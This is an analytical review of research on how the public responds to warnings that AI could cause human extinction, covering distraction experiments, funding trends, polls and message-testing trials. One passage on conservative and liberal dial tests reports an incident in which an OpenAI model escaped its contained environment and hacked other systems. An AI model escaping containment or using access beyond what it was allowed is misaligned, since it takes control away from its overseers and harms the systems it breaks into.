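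These thresholds are hard to reconcile with Parfit's view, which would make even a small chance of extinction extremely important. They are also hard to reconcile with the answers to a simpler question the researchers asked 185 Americans, 63% of whom agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. A poll that asks only about extinction will therefore make it look far more urgent than one that asks people to rank it against other issues.

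The researchers also tried teaching people to reason about unlikely disasters. In an experiment with 568 Americans, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by the size of its consequences, with examples such as a volcanic eruption, and then had to apply this method to extinction. Their priorities were almost identical to the control group's, at −0.69 and −0.68 respectively on a scale from −3 to +3.

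The trained group did give a lower median estimate of the chance of extinction, 5% compared with 12% in the control group. Careful thinking may have made people less alarmed. The trained group may also have ended up with a different kind of participant, because people who found the long training difficult could have dropped out or failed its comprehension checks.

This and the failed attempt to change priorities by comparing extinction with the loss of a city suggest that priorities are harder to change than moral rankings. But neither intervention asked people to think about lost future generations, the prompt that changed many answers in the 2019 research. Nobody seems to have tested whether that prompt changes support for a policy, or whether its effect outlasts the survey.

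The project at the Oregon Research Institute could fill part of this gap. Its researchers plan to measure which policies people prefer and how much they think action is needed when other global problems compete for attention. They also want to know how many people are indifferent to extinction or welcome it. The US National Science Foundation is funding the work until April 2028, and the institute has not yet posted results.

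## AI catastrophe messages and the judgment of risk

Research on how people respond to warnings that AI could cause human extinction began largely with the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to this risk lowers concern about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In three large experiments, such warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. But many critics who call extinction talk a distraction worry mainly about its effect on laws and funding, and a survey of the public can't show whether they are right about that.

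### What the critics claim

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present problems spread after the May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explained how this might happen. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and money spent on one risk isn't available for another. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion concentrates on a few topics. Rules designed for a future superintelligence may also work poorly for present problems. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

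Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gave two other reasons. One was that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens arguments for regulation. The other was that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Both could be true even if the public worries about bias as much as ever.

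In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that the conflict comes from a way of reasoning in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, outweighs any present harm. As evidence that this reasoning affects funding, they note that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

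The UK House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, argue that this distraction hides the growing concentration of economic and computing power.

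The argument returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) replied that a decade of such warnings had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after each one. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also treats the warnings as a form of advertising. The science writer Ball (2026) argues that they distract from AI's real problems in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

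*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the investment version into two steps. Talk of extinction has to cause hype and investment, and the hype then has to draw attention away from present harms. Either step could fail. ChatGPT's success could instead explain the investment, and faster AI development could then have caused the fear of extinction. Warnings and investment would then rise together, as Marcus observes, even if the warnings attracted no investors.

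### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings distract the public. They recruited 10,800 people for three experiments through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

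Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In February they rated "capability", meaning whether AI will or could cause an outcome. In May they rated likelihood and impact, and in June they rated all three. In February and May, each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, such as one existential risk and one immediate harm. In June, each person rated all the statements.

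The table shows the differences in ratings between people who read catastrophe headlines and the control group. The corrected p-values account for the large number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Difference | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
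| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

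The headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the increase was about half as large relative to the scale's range, and it was not significant after the correction. The researchers suspected that capability ratings mixed likelihood with impact, so participants might have come to see a catastrophe as more probable, more serious, or both.

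Six of the seven estimates for ratings of immediate harms rose, whereas they should have fallen if catastrophe headlines distract people from those harms. The increase in February was clear. People may have reasonably inferred that if AI might be powerful enough to end humanity, it could also do smaller kinds of damage. The headlines could also have made people uneasy about AI in general.

In June, participants considered AI less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than of causing immediate harms, and thought a catastrophe was less likely within ten years. Even people who had just read about catastrophe were more concerned about immediate harms. Surprisingly, participants rated the impact of the two about equally, although a catastrophe would threaten all of humanity. They may have used the top few points of the scale for anything serious. Because ratings barely differed between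 catastrophe and harms such as biased decisions, the question is also unlikely to detect small changes in how much people care about either.

### How small a distraction could they have detected?

We can estimate standard errors from the estimates and p-values in the table. For the impact of immediate harms in June, the standard error is about 0.15 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.18 to 0.40. For likelihood, the interval is about −0.18 to 0.32. The June experiment is therefore good evidence against a fall of more than about 0.2 points in either rating on a ten-point scale, at least right after people read the headlines.

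The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 0.4 points in either rating, which is a d of 0.2 if the standard deviation was about two points. This is less sensitive than one might expect with a total of 10,800 people, probably because only some of them answered each question. If four equal groups of 1,200 had all rated every outcome in June, the standard error would have been closer to 0.08 than to 0.15.

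The best evidence for distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the May experiment, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The June experiment could reliably detect a fall of that size but found a small rise. The two results differ by 0.53 points, more than chance would usually produce (p of about 0.01), so something about the experiments may have differed. In May, half of the participants were British, and each participant rated only one immediate harm.

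A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction. That is compatible with no change, but also with a fall of a third of a point. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair, but the claim in the article's title that existential risk narratives "do not distract" is a little too strong.

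Even if the fall in May was real, people may not have become less concerned. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might be as worried about unemployment as before but rate job losses 7 instead of 8, because extinction now seems to deserve the 10. To distinguish this from a real loss of concern, researchers could ask a question whose answers have a fixed meaning, such as how much public money to spend on retraining workers.

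### What the ratings leave out

People can rate every risk highly when they rate each one separately, but a government has to divide a limited budget among them. In the research by Coleman and colleagues, people judged extinction risk to be far more urgent on its own than when they ranked it against other issues. Messages about AI catastrophe could likewise distract people from other risks when they have to choose between them, even if their separate ratings stay the same.

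The capability ratings offer slight evidence of this. In June, the catastrophe headlines raised the rating for catastrophe by 0.25 and the rating for immediate harms by 0.12 on the five-point scale, so the gap between them narrowed by about 0.13. In February it narrowed by 0.10. Immediate harms still rated higher, and concern about them did not fall. The narrower gap could matter if lawmakers divide their time according to which problems worry voters most, though the change is small.

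Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two experiments. They also measured support for a petition on responsible AI development, and in May they added questions about AI governance and policies. The published article does not report results for these outcomes, although the data are public. Its findings are therefore about how people judge risk, and the effect on policy support needs separate evidence.

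Another possible problem is that ratings of immediate harms may have been near the top of the scale. This would mainly hide increases, so it does not obviously explain why ratings did not fall. But it could hide a fall among people so worried that they would still choose 10 after becoming somewhat less concerned. The clear rise in February shows that at least those ratings had room to increase.

The procedure may be a bigger obstacle, because the survey named immediate harms and asked people to think about them, when a distraction would keep them from doing so. Outside a survey, distraction might mean that an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about biased hiring software, and readers never think about the software. Researchers could test this more directly by asking people to list their worries about AI before mentioning any particular harm, or by letting them choose which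 article to read next.

Five headlines are also very little compared with months of news coverage. By February 2024, most people in the control group had probably already seen warnings about AI extinction, so the experiments tested the effect of a few more. Repeated coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, concluding that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

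### Attention and money in 2023

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that extinction messages distract individuals from present harms. But it adds that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The events of 2023 offer a rough test. Between March and May, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and the extinction statement appeared. If extinction talk draws attention and money away from present harms, both should have fallen afterwards or grown more slowly than they otherwise would have.

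Google searches show no general fall in interest in AI's present harms as interest in extinction risk rises. One regression used data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in AI extinction risk affected searches for 14 related topics, controlling for interest in AI as a whole. The topics included algorithmic bias and several researchers and organisations that work on present harms. The estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero for ten topics. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose with interest in extinction risk. Searches for copyright and AI ethics fell by 0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations respectively for each standard deviation rise in interest in extinction risk, but both were more popular after the spring of 2023 than in the months before.

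These estimates rest on the strong assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search. For example, a lawsuit by authors against an AI company could raise interest in copyright in a week when extinction was out of the news, and this would look like distraction in the regression.

Grants to some of the best-known organisations also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on such harms, but did not say when they would spend it.

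These figures make an immediate collapse in funding implausible. They can't show what would have happened without talk of extinction, because the release of ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, and the grants might have grown even faster without that talk. Foundations can also take many months to change their priorities. Similarly, the $336 million that Müller and Spielkamp cite came at the expense of work on present harms only if the foundation would otherwise have spent it on that work, and it might have chosen pandemic preparedness instead.

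Extinction doesn't seem to have crowded out other topics in news coverage either. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used an AI model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from 16,312 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. Societal risks came first, followed by legal risks and risks to people's rights. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly found that journalists focus more on tangible harms to society than academic papers about AI risk do. But Allaham and colleagues couldn't collect most of the articles they had identified, because of paywalls and missing pages, and a count of topics doesn't show which stories reached ministers.

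In 2023, governments addressed both AI's present harms and the risk of extinction. In October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month focused more on extinction, with three of its four discussions of risk on related subjects and one on democracy, rights and fairness. The British government said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, international conferences still focused on AI safety in 2024, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025.

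The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument, but when Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared in 2025, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered individuals and the groups that influence policy separately, and thought neither had been distracted. In his view, people working on extinction risk and people working on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, starting with Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

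None of this evidence rules out the investment argument made by *Nature* and Marcus. Warnings might attract money to AI companies without affecting their critics' budgets, and testing that would require evidence about why investors invest.

### Objections to the 2023 statement

The wording of an extinction warning can affect how people respond to it. The statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, says that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" other large threats to society, such as pandemics and nuclear war. People can reject it because they doubt the danger, or because they accept some danger but dislike the comparison.

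Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the second kind of objection in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day the statement appeared. They wrote that a pandemic was still under way, that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that climate change was missing from the list. They asked whether extinction from AI was equally pressing. They argued that if the signatories thought it was, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres, and if not, AI's more urgent risks should come first.

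Ordinary people often gave similar reasons. In an earlier survey, the think tank Rethink Priorities had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans on Prolific for their opinion and their reasons. It then sorted the comments from the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a comment could fall under several.

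| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of the comments about other priorities mentioned the comparison directly. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change, which the statement leaves out. Among younger people who disagreed, 43.3% said that something else mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older ones, though the researchers had not planned this analysis.

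A warning about AI extinction reminded these people of other dangers. That is some evidence that such warnings don't distract people from problems outside AI, but it comes only from people who rejected the statement. Those who accepted it might have made climate change a lower priority without saying so.

The wording is also ambiguous. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, "alongside" could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it is roughly the same kind of danger, or only that it belongs somewhere on a list of risks. Someone could reject the first meaning and accept the last. The one in five who said that AI was not a threat yet may instead have disagreed about whether preparation has to begin before a danger arrives. One person wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". AI has improved a lot since 2023, so this objection may be less common now.

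The study can't show that the comparison reduced agreement, because everyone read the same statement. People may also invent reasons for a reaction they can't explain, and some would have disagreed whatever the wording. Randomly assigning people to read the statement with or without the words after "global priority" would test the effect directly. If more people agreed with the shorter version, the comparison would be reducing support for the statement. But readers also learn from the comparison how large a danger the signatories have in mind, so some of those who agreed with the shorter version might be thinking of lost jobs.

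People who doubt that AI could cause human extinction do not necessarily oppose AI policy. One person who rejected that risk still thought that AI "should be carefully used and monitored".

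## AI catastrophe messages, policy support and action

When people say that extinction warnings work, they often mean that the warnings raise support for AI regulation compared with no message. Those who say that the warnings fail often mean that some other message raises support more, so both claims can be true. Suppose 60% of people support a licensing law without any message, 65% after reading an article about extinction and 70% after reading one about job losses. The extinction article raised support by five points, but a campaign would have gained more from the article about jobs.

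Campaigners and consultancies have run much of the recent research, so most of it compares messages with each other, which helps a campaign choose which to use. Studies that compare an extinction warning with no message show whether the warning changes how people judge AI policy.

### Extinction warnings compared with no message

For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups to test the effect of warnings about AI. She probably ran the experiment in the summer of 2023, because she had one summer for the work and used questions from polls of that year. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the danger, the hopeful one stressed promising ways to reduce it, and the third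 moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of these articles.

The fearful article raised people's ratings of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, readers of the fearful article were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk "extremely low", and 9% of them called it "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with about 6.

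Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. She took this question from Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll of 2,444 Americans. All three articles increased support for such an agency. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations between two articles, so it could have missed a smaller advantage for the hopeful article.

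The results were different for a six-month pause in some AI development, where the fearful article had the strongest effect. Readers who felt more fear were more likely to support the pause, and those who felt more hope were less likely to. The fearful and hopeful articles also slightly increased people's intentions to read more about the risks and start a conversation about them in the next six months.

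These answers look fairly sensible. People who learn that AI is dangerous and that regulation could help have a reason to want a regulator, and those who learn that researchers are making progress have less reason to stop AI development altogether. Roniger's analysis supports this interpretation. Readers who thought regulation would be effective supported it more, which partly explained why the hopeful article did so well. But although Roniger randomly assigned the articles, she didn't randomly assign readers' beliefs about regulation. People who already like regulation probably also tend to call it effective, so this link doesn't prove that believing regulation is effective creates support for it.

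Roniger warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had struggled to choose a statistical analysis. She also used only one article for each tone. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on such risks, pointed out that the articles might have differed in some other way that mattered. Readers did find the fearful article less believable. The increase over the control group is the more reliable result because three articles produced it, although all three comparisons use the same control group.

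### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, an open letter demanded a pause from AI companies. The campaigner Chris Rose (2026) writes in *A Strategic Opportunity On AI* that AI leaders began to advocate one themselves in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of extinction. Rose wants governments to halt data centre construction, and objects that the steps proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are voluntary and would be decided by the industry. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), two Oxford professors, argue in *Expert Comment* that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn about their own technology.

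Someone asked about a pause today may therefore think of a company's plan, whereas a participant in Roniger's experiment would have thought of a restriction on companies. Distrust of the industry could now raise or lower support for a pause. A frightened reader might support it because the danger is real, or reject it because the people who created the danger are proposing it.

Many more people also know the argument now. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. A control group recruited now would include many people who had already read something like Roniger's fearful article, so one more article could have almost no measured effect even if such articles had persuaded millions of people in the meantime.

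### Extinction compared with other harms

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a preregistered trial in March 2026 to find out which AI harms move people to act. It had 3,467 British adults read about various harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index of mobilisation, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

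The 14 is a score on an index whose top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index expresses every harm relative to the most effective one. There are at least two ways to do that. The 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people acted, or that the text about extinction raised action by 14 points.

The index could give each harm's effect as a percentage of the largest effect. In that case, if the environmental text raised the share of people signing by 10 percentage points over a control text, the extinction text would have raised it by 1.4 points. If the environmental text raised it by 3 points, the extinction text would have raised it by 0.4 points.

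The other possibility is that the index averages several outcomes, each rescaled so that the least effective harm gets 0 and the most effective gets 100. Extinction could then score 14 if it came last on most outcomes but not all. Such an index doesn't measure the size of the differences. If 25% of people signed after reading about the least effective harm and 28% after reading about the most effective, rescaling would turn a 3-point gap into a 100-point gap. Even a message about a harm that scores 0 might increase action compared with no message.

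It's impossible to tell from the scores alone which of these is right, so they support little beyond a ranking. Some of the ranking may also be due to chance. Social Change Lab planned eight groups in its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money. If it kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points in signing between any two groups. The gap between the top and bottom of the index is more likely to be real than the order of harms with similar scores.

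The proposal also shows that the organisation wanted evidence AI safety campaigners could use immediately. That gave it a motive to find messages that work, but no obvious motive to find that messages about extinction fail, since many of those campaigners talk about extinction. The study's timing is a more serious concern. During one week of the study, the British press widely reported that people were using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images, and anger about child safety rose sharply in participants' written answers. Extinction might rank differently if the study were repeated after the warnings of September 2026.

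### The size of a policy effect

A separate American experiment gives some idea of how much a text about the top-scoring topic can change support for a policy. In a preregistered study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 people to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts described how AI could save energy, and two described how much energy it uses.

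On a scale from −100 to 100, the texts about AI's energy use lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29.4 points but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points. The control group averaged 41.7 on the regulation question, so most people were sympathetic to regulation before reading the texts.

The effect on policy is also uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues report a p-value of 0.027 from a one-sided test, which is legitimate because they predicted the direction in advance. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.054, and the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 11 points. If the groups were equal in size, the effect was roughly 0.1 standard deviations.

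Even a text on a topic that motivates people, paired with a policy that addresses exactly that topic, had a small effect on support. An extinction warning could score much lower than this text on an index and still produce only a few points less actual support. The comparison is rough, because Social Change Lab studied willingness to act in Britain, while Brodeur and colleagues studied policy preferences in the United States.

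The texts about energy use also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points. Hoes and Gilardi found a similar spread in the other direction, with headlines about catastrophe raising ratings of immediate harms. Messages about extinction are therefore not unusual in affecting views beyond their own topic.

### Choosing the most persuasive message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that extinction is a poor campaign theme. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was most likely and which was least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Each person answered 15 of these questions,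 so they saw each message three or four times.

Messages about jobs performed best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages well because people can't rate them all highly. But every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the average score across all messages has to be zero. One theme would still come last with a negative score if all 18 messages made people more willing to act, or if none had any effect. Without a control group, the study can't show whether a message about extinction raises support, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

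Each theme also had only three messages. One mental health message, about a chatbot that had seemed a good therapist, did so badly that it lowered that theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. The low score for extinction could likewise be partly due to how the researchers wrote those three messages.

People also had to predict what would move them, and such predictions can be wrong. According to the London School of Economics, a team led by Shreedhar asked people what kind of climate message would motivate them, and they preferred gentle, polite ones. But when the team tested messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent messages about floods close to home worked better, as did messages that told people what to do instead of asking them. This weakens any ranking based on what people expect to persuade them. It doesn't show that messages about extinction work, though,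 because local flooding is the kind of nearby harm that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend emphasizing.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups hint at the same problem. Participants cared a lot about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Yet people chose jobs most often as the theme likely to make them act.

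The paper is openly advocacy. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to involve the public in AI risk, and they and their co-authors write that "we need to mobilize at least some groups of the public". All four take extinction risk seriously and want to reduce it by talking about other things. Any bias they have is therefore towards a strategy they already favoured, and does not reflect doubt about the danger.

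They offer terror management theory as one explanation for the low score, arguing that reminders of death make people defensive and lead them to dismiss a message as stark as "everyone dies". The large replications give little reason to expect this reaction, and Roniger's most frightening article raised readers' estimates of the risk more than the gentler ones did. But her readers found it less credible, so a milder version of the claim may be true.

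Dramatic promises seem to share the weakness of dramatic warnings, which also counts against fear of death as the explanation. The consultancy Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports a randomised test of pro-AI arguments on 2,004 British adults. A modest promise of shorter waiting times and better care in the National Health Service persuaded people more than grand visions of how AI might transform society. Perhaps people discount any large claim about the future, whether frightening or wonderful.

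None of these trials tests whether concern about jobs and children would create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, as Trippenbach and colleagues hope. It might not, because a parent who worries about chatbots may want age checks and a worker who fears redundancy may want retraining, and neither measure stops a company from building a system it can't control. To find out, researchers would need to ask people who have read about jobs or children whether they support safety tests for the most powerful models, and compare their answers with those of people who have read about extinction.

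### What the alternatives do to the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much the question affects support for a policy. The June 2026 survey asked 1,007 likely American voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The questions covered partly different policies, so wording alone doesn't explain the 19-point range.

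A cleaner comparison comes from questions that kept one option and changed what people could choose instead.

| Options | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

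Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI dropped by 42 points when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. No message in the trials above had an effect nearly that large. Many voters wanted the government to act, and a ban was the only action the first question offered, so the drop doesn't reflect a change in their views about AI.

This affects how to read Roniger's result on the pause, because her question described the debate about a pause but offered no milder alternative. Some of the extra support after the fearful article may have come from readers who wanted stricter rules but would have chosen safety standards over a pause if given the option. An experiment could test this by giving readers of the article and a control group the same list of options, from no new rules to a permanent ban, and asking each person to choose one.

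Agreement is highest when a question names the danger and offers no alternative. In the same survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Some of them may have accepted only half of that statement, and people tend to agree with survey statements anyway. 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it, but only 21% chose the ban. These results are hard to reconcile unless many people think that mandatory standards would achieve the same thing.

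### Conservatives and liberals

An extinction warning might raise support in one party and lower it in the other, leaving the average unchanged. There is little sign of this so far, mainly because the parties already hold very similar views on AI policy. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. The widest gap in its survey was on export controls, where 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats favored the stricter position. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults, in which two thirds thought the government had done too little about AI. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to give that answer, whereas the gap between them on many other issues is 65 points or more.

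Terror management theory suggests that a reminder of death makes people defend their party's position. On AI regulation, people would have little party position to defend, because ordinary voters don't yet seem to see the issue as belonging to either party, though that could change. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and counted signatures on real online petitions. They concluded in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation. They studied AI's effect on the economy, not extinction, but an extinction warning that people associate with one party could also mobilise fewer people.

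Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to providing evidence on how conservatives and liberals each react to messages about catastrophe. In a dial test, people turn a dial to record their moment-to-moment reactions as they listen to a message. Engagious, a research firm, held two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women.

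The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked other systems, including those of the company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that talk of future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering.

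People who took catastrophe more seriously after hearing about a real escape may simply have updated their beliefs, so the change in reaction doesn't show that they were irrational. A real escape is evidence about what AI systems can do, and it is better evidence than the opinion of an executive who may have something to sell.

It is unclear how much of the change came from the incident, because the second script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction and replaced a weak argument, that AI makes people dumber, with a stronger one, that it is dehumanising. The firm had no control group and did not quantify the effect. Focus groups are useful for finding arguments worth testing, and a randomised trial comparing the two versions of this passage would be cheap.

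In the first round, participants supported all six proposed interventions, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but accepted specific rules. If these findings hold in larger samples, a campaign for those rules doesn't need to persuade people that AI could end humanity, and an extinction warning has little room to increase support for them.

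### From support to action

Majority support for regulation has not put much pressure on governments. Rob Wiblin of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. SmarterArticles makes a similar point about the Americans who expect AI to destroy humanity but keep using chatbots. In the YouGov survey, 85% of chatbot users found them at least somewhat helpful.

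Using a chatbot is a poor test of whether someone's fear of AI is sincere, though. A person who gives it up loses a useful tool without changing the chance of extinction. People who fear climate change still take hot showers for similar reasons. Political acts such as signing a petition are a better measure, because they are meant to change what governments or companies do.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether messages that increase support for a policy also increase action. In two preregistered experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The control group talked with a model about something neutral. Participants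 had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address to sign, and the researchers counted only people who finished signing.

The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, average support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, so a study that measured support alone would have found a small effect and missed the increase in signing.

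The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, models that concentrated on facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other approaches, but both raised signing by about the same amount. In the second, the factual approach was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

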